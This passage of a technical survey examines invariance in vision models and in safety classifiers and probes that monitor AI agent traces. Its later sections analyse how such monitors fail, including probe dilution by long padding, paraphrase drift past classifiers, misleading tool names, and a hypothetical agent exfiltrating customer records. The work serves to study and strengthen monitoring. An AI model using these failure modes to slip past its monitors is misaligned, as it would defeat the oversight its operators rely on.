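Each λ is an eigenvalue of K and measures how strongly the kernel supports one pattern of labels around the ring. Here the labels y switch sign at every step, and λₐ is the eigenvalue for that pattern, so K⁻¹y equals y/λₐ. Every diagonal entry of K⁻¹ is the average of 1/λ over all the eigenvalues. The formula then follows from the standard result that the error on a left-out point i is (K⁻¹y)ᵢ / (K⁻¹)ᵢᵢ.

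The smallest case has four pictures: a 5 and a 3, each shown upright and upside down. Let s be the similarity between the two orientations of one digit and b the similarity between any 5 and any 3. Then λₐ = 1 + s − 2b, and the other eigenvalues are 1 + s + 2b and 1 − s, which occurs twice. The table gives the prediction for the missing upright 5, whose correct label is +1.

| Similarity between orientations of one digit (s) | Similarity between different digits (b) | Prediction for the missing 5 |
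|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.6 | −2.02 (wrong) |
| 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.02 (barely right) |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.74 (right) |
| 1.0 | 0.2 | 1.00 (exact) |

The change from the first row to the second illustrates Perin and Deny's first condition for success, that the classes lie far enough apart. Their second condition is that the orbits are densely sampled, so that a missing view has close neighbours of the same class, and the third row shows the effect of closer neighbours. In the digit experiment, accuracy on the missing orientation rose gradually with the number of training orientations, with no sudden jump. Perin and Deny conclude that conventional networks fill gaps from nearby examples and have no mechanism for learning the symmetry itself.

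In the last row, the network treats both orientations as identical, as built-in invariance does. Perin and Deny prove that a convolutional network that averages its features over all positions is invariant to shifts, and its measured error on a missing shift was zero to numerical precision. With an ordinary fully connected last layer instead, the same network generalized poorly even to missing shifts, so equivariant layers were not enough without pooling. For rotations, which convolution doesn't cover, the pooled network's errors were low but not zero. Perin and Deny suspect that it recognized small strokes that look alike in several orientations.

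The theory assumes infinitely wide networks and a kernel that doesn't change during training. For pairs of real digits, Perin and Deny also have to average the similarities to make them fit the ring. Even so, the formula tracked the errors of most of the ordinary-sized networks they trained on digit pairs. The formula is harder to reconcile with the results of Cooper and colleagues, whose networks had some success after large in-plane rotations, even though training contained no nearby picture of the same object. The difference may arise because objects in the same class share parts, such as the wings of airplanes, while the formula considers digits only in pairs from different classes. The disagreement may also be smaller than it looks, because accuracy barely exceeded chance at some of the orientations that Cooper and colleagues counted as successes.

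The guarantee Gerken and Kessel proved for ensembles does not settle the question either, because it requires training on every transformed version of every training example, and the missing 5s violate that condition.

### Small shifts in trained and built-in systems

Convolutional networks handle even shifts less reliably than the zero error above suggests. *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?* (Azulay and Weiss, 2018) reports that moving a picture by a single pixel can change a convolutional network's output. Many such networks keep only every second feature at several layers to save computation. Suppose a filter responds with 9 at position 3 and 0 elsewhere, and the next layer keeps positions 1, 3 and 5, so the maximum is 9. If the picture moves by one pixel, the response moves to position 4, which the layer discards, and the maximum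 falls to 0. A shift of two pixels would move the response to position 1 or 5, which the layer keeps, so the maximum would still be 9.

*Lost in Translation* (Shifman and Weiss, 2024) tested both remedies, varied training data and specialized architecture, on later models. In open-CLIP and DINO-v2, which were trained on very large and varied image collections, a one-pixel shift significantly changed the features of about 40% of test images. Networks designed to handle shifts did better but still failed on 11% of images.

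Those architectures guarantee invariance to cyclic shifts, in which the pixels that leave on one side return on the other. Perin and Deny's digits also moved this way. When a real camera moves slightly, the picture loses a column of pixels on one side and gains new ones on the other. Like a rotation in depth, this shift reveals something the first picture did not contain, so the guarantee does not apply to it. For these small shifts, the imperfect built-in invariance was still more reliable than invariance learned from very large datasets, but the comparison doesn't include larger changes.

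### Measuring invariance on shifted data

Accuracy mixes two questions, whether the output stays the same and whether it is correct. Kvinge and colleagues therefore measure invariance separately. For a set D of test inputs and a group G of transformations, their deviation measure is

deviation = (1 / |D||G|) · Σ m(f(gx), f̂(x)), summed over all x in D and g in G

Here f̂(x) is the average output over the orbit of x, and m is a distance between outputs. If a classifier gives four rotations of a picture the scores 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, the average is 0.75. When m is the absolute difference, the deviation is 0.1. A perfectly invariant classifier has a deviation of 0. The equivariance version of the formula compares f(gx) with a transformed reference output instead.

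The choice of f and m can reverse a comparison. When f is the network's internal features, Kvinge and colleagues divide by the typical distance between the features of different pictures, because otherwise shrinking all the features would lower the network's deviation. When f is the final class probabilities, they use the Kullback–Leibler divergence for m.

Kvinge and colleagues trained ten ordinary convolutional networks on randomly rotated digits, and ten networks designed to be equivariant to rotations by 45 degrees. All exceeded 98% accuracy. The equivariant networks had more invariant features and outputs when measured by ordinary distance, but the ordinary networks were more invariant when measured by the angle between feature vectors (cosine similarity). Kvinge and colleagues suggest that the equivariant networks keep rotated versions of one picture closer together, while the ordinary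 networks spread different pictures further apart, which lowers their deviation when it is divided by the distance between different pictures.

They then measured all the networks on pictures unlike the training digits, where Lyle and colleagues had found learned invariance unsteady. The ordinary networks' features were far more invariant than those of untrained networks, so training had taught them something about rotation that carried over to the new pictures. The equivariant networks' features were more invariant still, but this difference was small compared with the gap between trained and untrained networks.

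The ranking was different for the final outputs, where the untrained networks were the most invariant, probably because they barely respond to their input. The equivariant networks were again more invariant than the ordinary trained ones. A trained network could also look invariant on distant data because it barely responds to its input, so a low deviation there is evidence of useful invariance only if the network still distinguishes pictures that differ in content. Kvinge and colleagues conclude that learned invariance generalizes mildly, and that equivariant architectures may be the safer choice when invariance is critical and unfamiliar data are likely.

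Pretraining also affects invariance. On overhead pictures of ships, networks that started from ImageNet weights had less rotation-invariant features than networks trained from scratch, but were slightly more accurate. ImageNet contains few upside-down objects, and its influence persisted through 10,000 further training steps. In a separate test on mirror images, Kvinge and colleagues found that SimCLR was the most invariant of four pretrained networks. Its training loss rewards similar features for a picture and its altered copies, as consistency training does.

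### Unusual poses and the comparison with people

The experiments above used mostly small networks. *Progress and limitations of deep networks to recognize objects in unusual poses* (Abbas and Deny, 2022) tested 38 large networks on 17 objects in unusual orientations. Accuracy was 14.5 to 45.5 percentage points lower than on upright objects. Architecture made little difference. Networks trained on hundreds of millions of images or more were generally the most robust.

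Most of these networks were only slightly better at rotations in the image plane than at rotations in depth. This differs from Cooper and colleagues' result, probably because ordinary photographs show few objects in every orientation, so the networks had few examples from which to generalize in-plane invariance. The best network, which had trained with rotated images, handled rotations of the whole picture well but was less reliable when the object turned in depth, or when it turned in the image plane against an upright background.

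Combining changes lowered accuracy further. When Abbas and Deny rotated objects around all three axes and also changed their size, accuracy fell by 24.5 to 78.2 points. For most networks, accuracy under both changes was close to the product of the accuracies under each. By that rule, a network that is right 90% of the time under each of five changes would be right only 59% of the time under all five together (0.9⁵). On videos filmed by walking around real objects, accuracy was only about 5 points lower on average than on ordinary photographs, though the people filming may not have captured the most unusual angles.

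In *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses*, Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues (2024) gave people and models the same pictures with a choice of two labels, so guessing would score 50%. Half of the 24 people saw each picture for 40 milliseconds and the other half for 150, and a pattern of visual noise followed each picture. Everyone then saw the same pictures again with no time limit.

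| Viewer | Upright objects | Rotated objects |
|---|---|---|
| People, unlimited time | 98.0% | 98.9% |
| People, 150 milliseconds | 98.0% | 88.4% |
| People, 40 milliseconds | 90.2% | 69.8% |
| Five vision networks, average | 99.6% | 67.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 100% | 97.7% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 84.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94.1% | 62.5% |

People who had time to look had no trouble recognizing objects in unusual poses, and took about two seconds on average. With only 40 milliseconds to look, they did about as well as the vision networks. Ollikka and colleagues infer that people need additional processing to recognize a rotated object. If so, human robustness does not come from a single pass through features that are already invariant. People under time pressure also made different mistakes from the networks. All five networks mistook a rotated stretcher for a matchstick, apparently because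 of the stretcher's legs, while most people recognized its overall structure.

The test was somewhat unfair to the networks. Ollikka and colleagues chose 45 of the 96 rotated pictures because another vision network, EfficientNet, had misclassified them, and they used its incorrect label as the wrong answer choice. On the other 51, the five networks averaged 80%, still well below people, who were almost always right.

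Gemini's score shows that a trained model can match people on this test without any architecture designed for rotation in depth, as far as its developer has disclosed. The score doesn't show whether the model worked back from the two labels to the picture, as a person might, or did well for some other reason. Its training data may have contained more unusual poses, in which case the poses were not unseen conditions for Gemini. The language models in the table date from 2024 and newer ones have replaced them, so their individual scores are weak evidence about current systems.

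More recent tests often measure whether models can identify the rotation itself. *RotBench* (2025) tests whether a model can name the angle of a picture turned by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees, which was difficult even for the leading models of the time. In *Rotated, but How Far?* (2026), nine open vision-language models could usually tell whether an object had turned (84.2%). On two tasks that required judging how far it had turned, they scored 37.1% and 39.2%, compared with 93.3% and 88.9% for people and 33.3% for chance. Proprietary models scored higher but showed the same pattern.

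These are tests of equivariance, and a model whose features were perfectly invariant to rotation would fail them, so the failures don't show that the models mislabel rotated objects. In these tests, the models' outputs change with rotation but don't track its size, which makes it hard for a later step to correct for the change.

The training objective seems to affect how stable features are when the viewpoint changes. *Evaluating Foundation Models' 3D Understanding Through Multi-View Correspondence Analysis* (2025) compares how well models match the parts of objects across views. The three generations of DINO, whose consistency training aligns the features of altered copies of one picture, were the most stable, and the latest generation did best. SigLIP2 and two other models with different objectives were substantially worse. The models also differ in size and training data, so the comparison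 supports consistency training but does not isolate its effect.

The strongest recent result for learned invariance comes from training on several views at once. In *Human-level 3D shape perception emerges from multi-view learning*, Bonnen, Malik and Kanazawa (2026) tested VGGT, a model that had learned to predict the camera's position and the distance to each surface from pictures of the same scene. It has no built-in knowledge of objects. Without any training on the task, VGGT matched human accuracy on an established test of 3D shape perception, which Bonnen and colleagues say no earlier model had done.

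VGGT was trained to work out how the view changes when the camera moves, which is closer to equivariance than to ignoring viewpoint. It also saw real scenes from many positions, so it was already familiar with changes of viewpoint, although the shapes in the test were new to it. In Cooper and colleagues' terms, it had an enormous number of fully seen objects. Bonnen and colleagues' result is good evidence that learned knowledge of viewpoint can extend to new objects, even for rotations in depth, if the training data show how views of the same thing are related.

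## What corresponds to viewpoint in text and in agent traces

A program can compute every in-plane rotation of a picture from the picture, but it can't compute the view from behind the object. Similarly, a program can compute some changes to text and agent traces from the original, but not others. Averaging over the versions of an input produced by a set of changes guarantees exact invariance only if a program can apply each change to any input, each change is reversible, and any two changes in a row are equivalent to another change in the set. The guarantee is useful only if the changes also preserve the label.

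| What changes | Can a program apply it? | Is it reversible? | Is the set closed? | Does the label stay the same? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amount of surrounding text | Yes | Only if the program can tell which part is new | For adding text, but not for removing it | Usually |
| Order of independent documents | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, if they really are independent |
| Names of identifiers | Yes | Yes, if no two things get the same name | Yes | Yes, if the names carry no information of their own |
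| Reversible encoding | Yes, for a known encoding | Yes | Depends on the encoding | Usually |
| Log format | Yes, for documented formats | Yes, if no field disappears | Yes, among formats with the same fields | Yes, if no field disappears |
| Language | Only approximately | Only approximately | No | Usually |
| Paraphrase | Only by sampling from a language model | No | No | Usually, for a single step |
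| Tone | Only by sampling from a language model | No | No | Often, but tone can separate a threat from a joke |
| Tool set | Only by running the agent again | No | No | Not reliably |
| Scaffold | Only by running the agent again | No | No | Not reliably |

Reordering documents and renaming identifiers pass every test, under conditions that a designer can check. They are the closest counterparts of in-plane rotation.

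Some encodings fail the test of closure even though they lose no information. ROT13 moves every letter 13 places along the alphabet, so applying it twice restores the original, and "apply ROT13" and "do nothing" together form a group. Base64 rewrites a text using 64 characters and makes it about a third longer each time, so repeated encoding never restores the original. Most ordinary sentences also aren't valid Base64, so a program can't decode them. A designer can instead list known encodings, decode any input that uses one, and classify the result, but this doesn't cover a cipher that a user invents and explains in the prompt.

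### Renaming and reordering

If tool names come from a fixed list of n names, the one-to-one replacements are the n! permutations of that list, and they form a group. A long list has too many permutations to average over, but a converter can replace the names with TOOL_1, TOOL_2 and so on, in order of first appearance, so that the converted trace is the same whatever the tools were called. If the order of the tool list can also vary, this numbering fails because reordering the list changes the numbers. The converter has to number the tools by something that neither change affects, such as the alphabetical order of their descriptions.

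Replacing tool names with neutral ones loses information when a name is the only evidence of what a tool does, so the converter has to keep the descriptions. Neutral names can also protect the classifier from misleading names, because an attacker could call a tool "backup_notes" when its description shows that it sends files to an outside address.

The best-developed example of built-in invariance to reordering comes from computer code. *Exploiting Code Symmetries for Learning Program Semantics* (Pei, Li and colleagues, 2023) uses the fact that "x=2; y=4" and "y=4; x=2" do the same thing. Its model, SymC, builds a graph in which each statement is a node and an arrow joins two statements if their order matters, for instance when one writes a value that the other reads. SymC then adds distances in this graph to a transformer's attention scores, in place of the usual information about position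 in the text. Reordering independent statements therefore only reorders the features, and a pooling step makes the final answer exactly invariant, as in the construction p(φ(gx)) = p(φ(x)).

Pei and colleagues tested how often a model's suggested name for a function changed when they reordered statements without changing what the code did. The table gives some of their results. F1 measures the quality of the names, out of 100.

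| Model | F1, original order | F1, new order | Share of predictions that changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| SymC | 36.3 | 36.3 | 0% |
| WizardCoder | 33.9 | 34.6 | 14% |
| Code Llama | 31.7 | 31.4 | 18% |
| GPT-4 | 30.3 | 30.7 | 43% |
| GGNN | 1.6 | 1.6 | 7% |

GPT-4's average quality stayed nearly the same although 43% of its answers changed, because gains on some functions offset losses on others. A developer who compares only average accuracy before and after a change can therefore miss most of the instability. GGNN, a graph network, had the steadiest predictions of any model except SymC, but almost all of them were wrong.

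SymC's guarantee depends on ignoring some changes in order but not others. On another task, predicting which region of memory an instruction uses, SymC scored 14.5% higher than a version that ignored all order and 36.4% higher than one that used ordinary positions, with the same number of weights in all three. The graph also has to be conservative, so Pei and colleagues treat any two statements that access memory as dependent. This misses some harmless reorderings but avoids treating a harmful one as harmless.

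SymC has no built-in invariance to variable renaming. Pei and colleagues say their framework could cover renaming, since it is a permutation of the vocabulary, but they tested it as one of several unseen changes. Others included swapping "for" loops with "while" loops and inserting an unused statement. Across these tests, SymC outperformed GPT-4 by 16.1% and WizardCoder by 1.6%, but Code Llama outperformed SymC by 10%. Pei and colleagues attribute Code Llama's lead to its training on large amounts of code and ordinary text. The result supports a mixed design, since SymC was better on reordering, which its guarantee covers, and broad training did better on the rest. However, these models are old, and none of the tasks was a safety task.

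A designer could draw a similar graph for an agent's tool calls. Reading file A and reading file B would be independent, while writing a file and then sending it would not. But unlike a programmer, who writes a program's statements in advance, an agent chooses each call after reading the earlier results. Moving a call earlier in the record can produce a trace in which the agent acts on information it hasn't seen yet. The damage may be the same in either order, but the reordered trace gives different evidence about what the agent knew.

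### Adding text around a request

Inserting and deleting text don't fit the group framework. Pei and colleagues note that these operations are not invertible and would need a weaker structure called a semigroup, in which combining two operations gives another in the set but inverses need not exist. The averaging proof relies on inverses, so it doesn't apply to insertion and deletion.

Adding 500 lines in front of a request gives the model more to read and also raises the position number of every token in the request. The second change is an exact symmetry in many language models. In *A Measure-Theoretic Analysis of Reasoning in Transformers*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) isolated it by raising the position numbers without adding text. Twelve models that learn a separate vector for each position, such as GPT-2, lost 13 to 52 percentage points of accuracy when all positions rose by 256.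 In 21 models whose attention depends on position only through the distance between tokens, shifts of several kinds and sizes changed 40 of 948,000 answers.

This invariance is as narrow as the invariance of convolutional networks to shifts. When Zhang and colleagues kept the beginning of the prompt in place and moved the rest by 64 positions, accuracy changed by up to 44 points, and distance-based models were affected too. Rounding can also break the invariance. In a lower-precision number format, one family of distance-based models lost 28 to 36 points when all positions rose by 1,024. Real text in front of a request adds content as well as shifting positions, and no position scheme can make a model ignore the added content.

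### Paraphrase and translation

In a group, a version of a version is always a version of the original, so every input belongs to exactly one orbit.

Paraphrases don't have this property. Consider three questions:

- How do I get into my account without the password?
- How do I get into an account without the password?
- How do I get into someone's account without their password?

A paraphrasing program might accept two rewordings in a row that together turn a request for help with a forgotten password into a question about how to break into another person's account. A classifier that is exactly invariant to both steps has to give the first and last questions the same verdict.

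A stricter filter slows this drift but doesn't prevent it. Suppose a program measures the distance between the meanings of two texts and accepts a rewording if the distance is at most 0.1. After k rewordings, the text can be up to 0.1k from the original. If a harmless request is 0.4 from a harmful one, four rewordings can be enough to turn one into the other. Lowering the limit to 0.05 raises that minimum to eight.

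A designer could try to restore the group by counting two texts as versions of each other only if they mean exactly the same thing. This relation is transitive, and the permutations that keep each text in its own class form a group. But to use that group, a program would have to decide whether any two texts mean exactly the same thing. That decision would then be the difficult part of the classification, and the averaging would add little.

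Translation fails for a related reason. German has an informal "du" and a formal "Sie" where English has "you", so two different German sentences can have the same English translation, and no program can recover the original from the English alone. A round trip through several languages can lose further distinctions and may produce a sentence that no single translation would have.

Paraphrase is harder to formalize than rotation in depth because rotations form a group. But it is easier in another respect, because a faithful paraphrase usually still contains the whole request, while turning a car hides some of its surfaces. A model that understands the language therefore has everything it needs in a single version. A log that omits or truncates a tool's output is a closer counterpart to a hidden surface.

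### One trace under three changes

Suppose a company asks an agent to summarize its sales. The agent is allowed to read customer records but not to send them outside the company. In a harmful trace, the agent calls list_tables to see what the database contains, then query_db to read 40,000 customer records, then upload_file to send those records to an outside address.

A developer first renames the three tools to tool_a, tool_b and tool_c in both the calls and the descriptions. Every event in the trace stays the same, and restoring the old names recovers the original trace. A classifier should still flag the renamed trace.

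The developer then converts the log from JSON, a structured data format, into plain text. The label again stays the same, as long as the converter keeps every field. If it drops the upload's destination, the text no longer shows whether the records left the company.

For the third change, the developer replaces upload_file with a tool that sends email with small attachments. No program can edit the old trace to show what would have happened, so the developer has to run the agent again. Suppose that in ten new runs, the agent emails the records in small batches six times and stops four times because the file is too large. The ten traces, six harmful and four harmless, record different events rather than ten views of one event.

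Pooling scores over such runs would produce errors even with a perfect classifier. The classifier would score the six harmful traces 1 and the four harmless ones 0, for an average of 0.6, so pooling with a threshold of 0.5 would flag all ten. Consistency training would be just as damaging, because it would penalize the classifier for distinguishing the harmful traces from the harmless ones.

A developer can still use the new runs as training data, but somebody has to label each one. Rewriting 10,000 labelled traces in five log formats takes no new labels, while running the same 10,000 tasks in five scaffolds produces 50,000 traces that each need their own. This is the main difference between agent traces and pictures, since an airplane keeps the same label when it is turned.

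### How a change spreads through a run

Lv, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Agents Generalize to the Open World?*, describe why the changes build up. At step t the agent has a history hₜ, which contains the user's request and all earlier actions and observations. It chooses an action aₜ based on hₜ, receives an observation oₜ, and continues with

hₜ₊₁ = (hₜ, aₜ, oₜ)

A different observation at step 2 becomes part of the agent's history at every later step and can alter every later action. If each step of a 50-step run has an independent 2% chance of going differently, the probability that the whole run stays the same is 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%.

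Lv and colleagues distinguish four kinds of shift. The user's request can change in wording or intent. The tools can change, as when a function gets a new name, a familiar name refers to a different function, or the tools depend on each other in a new order. The observations can change, for example when a tool returns an error, an empty result or a table instead of JSON. All three can change together when the agent moves to a new domain, such as from looking up addresses to booking medical appointments.

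For a safety classifier, these categories mix nuisance variables with changes that can affect the label. Renaming a tool is a nuisance change if its function stays the same, but a familiar name on a different function can mislead any classifier that judges calls by their names. Whether an error message matters depends on what the agent does after reading it.

Even an unintended change can alter a run. Servers process requests in batches, and the batch size slightly changes the rounding in the model's arithmetic. In *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, Khatri (2026) trained 768 activation probes on three language models and tested them with other batch sizes and number formats. At the end of a fixed prompt, 0.076% of the probes' classifications changed. On generated text, 0.12 to 0.15% changed if the two runs had the same tokens, but 12.9% changed if the tokens had diverged.

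Rounding alone changed the text. In one 16-bit number format, changing the batch size altered the first generated token for 2.1% of inputs, and by the twentieth token the two runs differed on 25% of them. In a 32-bit format, no generated token or verdict changed with the batch size. The probes' average accuracy again understated the number of changed verdicts, by a factor of two to nine.

Khatri's probes classified sentences from film reviews by sentiment and text messages as spam or not. The correct label depended only on the prompt, so when two runs on the same prompt gave different verdicts, one had to be wrong. With an agent, the correct label can also depend on the actions it generates, so some changed verdicts would be right. The inputs whose text diverged may also have been harder to classify from the start, so the divergence may not explain the whole 12.9%.

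This experiment separates the stability of the probe from the stability of the whole system, which a test of an agent monitor can easily confuse. A probe may be almost perfectly stable on a fixed trace while the whole system gives different verdicts on the same task. A developer can measure the probe's stability by replaying a stored trace with new names or formats. To measure the whole system's stability, the developer has to run the agent again and label the new trace.

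### The distance between two scaffolds

Zhang and colleagues measured how much traces differ between scaffolds. They described each coding trace by 16 numbers, such as how deeply its steps were nested and how many steps of each type it contained. They computed the Wasserstein distance between two groups of traces, which is the smallest average distance one group's points must move to match the other's. Two random samples from the same group also lie some distance apart, so Zhang and colleagues divided the distance between the groups by the larger of the two within-group distances.

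One comparison covered 554 software issues that agents had resolved in both SWE-agent and OpenHands, two coding scaffolds, and gave a ratio of 3.58. In the same study, the ratio was 1.48 for traces of heating and cooling an object in a simulated household, 4.11 for shopping sessions by people and by GPT-4, and 6.26 to 10.60 for three quite different environments. The coding traces all came from successful runs on the same issues, so neither the tasks nor the outcomes explain the distance. However, the SWE-agent runs used a Llama model with 70 billion parameters and the OpenHands runs used Qwen3-Coder-480B, so the difference in models may account for much of it.

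Zhang and colleagues ran one small model, Qwen3-8B, on 300 issues in OpenHands and in mini-SWE-agent, which gives the model only a command line.

| | mini-SWE-agent | OpenHands |
|---|---|---|
| Tool calls per run | 73.8 | 43.5 |
| Calls that read code, per run | 50.4 | 17.3 |
| Issues resolved | 1.7% | 6.4% |

The ratio was 2.19, below the 3 that Zhang and colleagues require to call two groups clearly separate. It isn't directly comparable with 3.58, because this experiment used only 150 traces per sample, and small samples tend to lie further apart even within one group. Each of the 16 numbers shifted by at least 1.95 times its usual variation within a scaffold.

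A safety classifier that had learned to treat heavy file reading as a sign of data theft would find almost three times as much of that reading in mini-SWE-agent. Converting both logs to one format wouldn't help, because the agent did do the extra reading. The difference in success rates shows that the scaffold changed what the agent achieved. Zhang and colleagues didn't run a safety classifier on these traces, so the experiment doesn't show how many verdicts would have changed.

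### Tests with new names and tools

In *Evaluating Generalization Mechanisms in Autonomous Cyber Attack Agents*, Ondřej, Shin and colleagues (2026) trained agents to find data on a server in a simulated company network and send it out. The agents trained on five versions of the network that differed only in their addresses. The researchers then tested them on a sixth version with new addresses. Choosing actions at random succeeded in 6% of attempts.

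One agent used a frozen language encoder to convert its observations into a vector and a small trained neural network to choose actions from that vector, much as an activation probe classifies a language model's activations. It won every game on the five computer networks used in training and none on the sixth. The encoder produced widely separated vectors for states that differed only in their addresses, and training on five address ranges hadn't made the small neural network ignore the difference.

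Another agent replaced addresses with descriptions such as "host with port 22 open", a form of canonicalization. It won 65.5% of games on the new network. Four of its five training runs had stopped at a win rate of at least 95% on the training networks, so the substitution didn't fully preserve performance. One possible reason is that when several machines match the same description, the agent picks one, typically at random. An agent built on a large language model, with no training on the game, won 95% of games on the new network. Broad pretraining thus did better than the hand-written descriptions, though it required far more computation per step. A classifier that only reads finished traces may depend less on exact addresses than these agents, which had to choose actions.

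Lv and colleagues tested whether training on altered traces makes an agent robust to changes in its tools. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 6,050 examples in a simulated environment with place searches and calculations, and used four difficult tests. In the first, a tool kept its familiar name but its description forbade its use. In the second, a tool directed the agent to a replacement. In the third, the agent had to use two tools in the reverse of their training order. In the fourth, a necessary tool failed and there was no alternative. The first three result columns give the change in accuracy from the unaltered environment, in percentage points. The last gives the share of cases in which the agent correctly refused to answer.

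| Altered examples in training | Familiar name, forbidden tool | Replacement tool | Reversed order | Refusals after a fatal failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −50.4 | −45.3 | −28.0 | 0.2% |
| Reworded names and descriptions | −14.9 | −34.2 | −10.6 | 2.1% |
| Unexpected feedback from tools | −30.1 | −3.2 | −27.0 | 1.7% |
| Fatal failures | −38.9 | −36.5 | −31.7 | 99.2% |
| All three kinds | −4.1 | −5.3 | −9.8 | 99.6% |

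Each kind of altered training example helped most on the test most similar to it, and some of the benefit extended to other tests. Reworded names and descriptions also helped when the order of the tools was reversed, but they barely improved refusals. Lv and colleagues generated the alterations without using the specific variations in the tests, but unexpected feedback and fatal failures appeared in both training and testing, so those tests used new examples of kinds of change already seen in training.

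Fine-tuning on unaltered traces also made the agent more fragile. Before fine-tuning, the same model lost 29.8, 8.5 and 8.5 points on the three accuracy tests, although it may have started with lower accuracy. A guard model fine-tuned on traces from one scaffold could become similarly dependent on that scaffold's conventions. The fine-tuned agents handled changes of format alone more easily, and performed well when tools returned plain text or tables instead of the JSON used in training.

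### Trace classifiers on new tasks and agents

Direct tests of trace classifiers are rarer. In *How to Speculate about Uncertainty in Agentic Coding?*, Grotov and Malykh (2026) predict whether an agent's next piece of code will run without an error. They use a small language model to measure how surprising each token in the agent's recent steps is. A logistic regression then combines 50 statistics of these measurements, computed separately for the agent's reasoning and its actions. The method predicts failure rather than harm, but its input is the same kind of trace that a safety classifier uses.

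Grotov and Malykh trained the predictor on 10,000 traces from Qwen3-Coder-480B in OpenHands. Its AUROC was 0.79 on new traces from the same collection, 0.76 on SWE-bench Verified (another set of software issues) and 0.77 on DA-Code (a set of data science tasks). The threshold set on the training data also transferred, wrongly blocking 14% of working actions on SWE-bench Verified and 16% on DA-Code.

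Changing the agent had a larger effect. The table gives the AUROC on SWE-bench Verified for each agent whose traces Grotov and Malykh used to fine-tune the small language model.

| Traces used for fine-tuning | Tested on Qwen3-Coder-480B | Tested on Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.61 | 0.60 |
| Qwen3-Coder-480B | 0.76 | 0.69 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.69 | 0.76 |
| Both | 0.76 | 0.75 |

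Training on one agent gave about half the possible improvement on the other. Training on both removed nearly all of the loss, but then neither agent was an unseen condition. Every number comes from a single run without a margin of error, so differences of one or two hundredths mean little.

All the traces came from OpenHands, so the effect of a new scaffold is untested. It is also unclear whether the tests include new tools, because Grotov and Malykh describe DA-Code in one place as a change of tool interface and in another as sharing the interface used in training.

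Among experiments on safety classifiers, Jiao and Anderson's comes closest to testing new environments. Their probe did much worse on benchmarks left out of its training, but tasks, tools and log formats could all differ between benchmarks. Feng and colleagues used only one scaffold. Neither experiment isolates the scaffold's effect. That would require training on several scaffolds and testing on another, with the same tasks and agent model.

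Hollinsworth and colleagues had more success with probes that were trained mostly on conversations and still worked well in two simulated agent environments. The tools and the scaffold can change what happens before the researchers' follow-up question, but the part of the input that the probes were trained to judge keeps a familiar form.

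## Long inputs: pooling compared with training on long examples

Researchers have compared built-in and learned invariance in a safety classifier most directly on one nuisance variable, input length. A developer who expects long inputs can change how an activation probe pools its token scores or add long examples to the training data. Kramár and colleagues tried both with probes on the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google language model, and tested the probes on harmful requests placed in very long prompts full of code.

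### Four pooling rules

Let sⱼ be the probe's score for token j in an input of n tokens. Each rule below combines these scores into one score for the whole input.

| Pooling | Formula | What it ignores |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | (s₁ + … + sₙ) / n | The order of the scores, and whether a high total comes from a few tokens or from many |
| Attention | Σ exp(aⱼ)·sⱼ / Σ exp(aⱼ) | The order of the scores, and almost everything about tokens with a low aⱼ |
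| Maximum | largest sⱼ | Every token except the highest-scoring one |
| Rolling window | largest mean of w neighbouring scores | Everything outside the best window, and the order of the scores inside it |

In attention pooling, the probe uses a second list of learned weights to compute aⱼ from the activation of token j. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) describes this probe as learning its pooling instead of fixing it. Part of the rule is still fixed, though. Training determines only which tokens count most, and the formula gives the same result for any order of the scores, whatever the weights are.

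Kramár and colleagues added refinements to their attention, maximum and rolling-window probes, which first pass each activation through a small neural network. These probes also have several "heads", each with its own learned weights, and add up the heads' results. The rolling-window probe takes an attention-weighted average within each ten-token window.

None of the four rules is invariant to length, because adding harmless text can change the result of each one. The maximum comes closest, since extra tokens can raise it but can't lower it as long as the scores of the original tokens stay the same. Only text placed before a request can change the request's activations, so code placed before it can hide it from a maximum-pooled probe, but code placed after it can't, apart from rounding effects.

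### How the pooled score changes with length

Suppose a harmful request has 20 tokens that each score 5, the prompt also contains n harmless tokens that each score −1, and the threshold is 0. The mean is

(20 × 5 − n) / (20 + n)

The mean score falls to zero at n = 100, and with any more harmless text, a classifier that uses the mean misses the request. At n = 900,000 the mean is −0.9999, while the maximum is still 5.

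Lowering the threshold for long inputs would not help mean pooling separate harmful prompts from harmless ones. The request raises the long prompt's mean score only 0.00013 above the −1 of a harmless prompt. If the harmless scores varied independently with a standard deviation of 1, the mean of 900,000 of them would have a standard deviation of about 0.001, eight times the effect of the request.

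Attention pooling delays this dilution. Suppose aⱼ is higher by an amount g for harmful tokens than for harmless ones, so each harmful token has exp(g) times the weight. The pooled score then falls to zero at n = 100 × exp(g). The probe needs a gap g of 4.6 to detect the request among 10,000 harmless tokens, and a gap of 9.1 to detect it among 900,000. Training on short inputs does little to widen the gap beyond what those inputs require. Training on long examples tends to widen it further, because the loss on them stays high until the gap is large enough. An attention probe can therefore handle long inputs in principle, but whether it does depends on its training data.

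The maximum has the opposite weakness, because every additional token is another chance of a false alarm. If each harmless token independently exceeds the threshold with probability one in a million, the probability of at least one false alarm is

1 − (1 − 0.000001)ⁿ

If each token independently has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 0.1% for 1,000 tokens and 59% for 900,000. To keep false alarms at 1% on the longer input, the probability per token would have to be about one in 90 million. A rate that low is hard to measure with short validation data. Kramár and colleagues had 8,283 harmless short prompts for validation, which would contain about four million tokens if they averaged 500 each.

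A rolling window filters out isolated errors. If one harmless token scores 5 and the other nine in a ten-token window score −1, their plain average is (5 − 9)/10 = −0.4, which is below the threshold. Two such tokens in the same window raise the average to 0.2 and cause a false alarm. If the errors are independent, the probability that two fall within ten tokens of each other anywhere in 900,000 tokens is less than 0.001%. The harmful request still scores 5 because its 20 tokens fill a whole window. The advantage will be smaller in real text, because neighbouring tokens share a context and tend to score high together.

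Local averaging with an exponential moving average does not give this protection. Each new average is half the new score plus half the previous average, and the probe takes the highest average. After a run of scores of −1, one harmless token that scores 5 raises the average to 0.5 × 5 − 0.5 × 1 = 2, which is enough for a false alarm.

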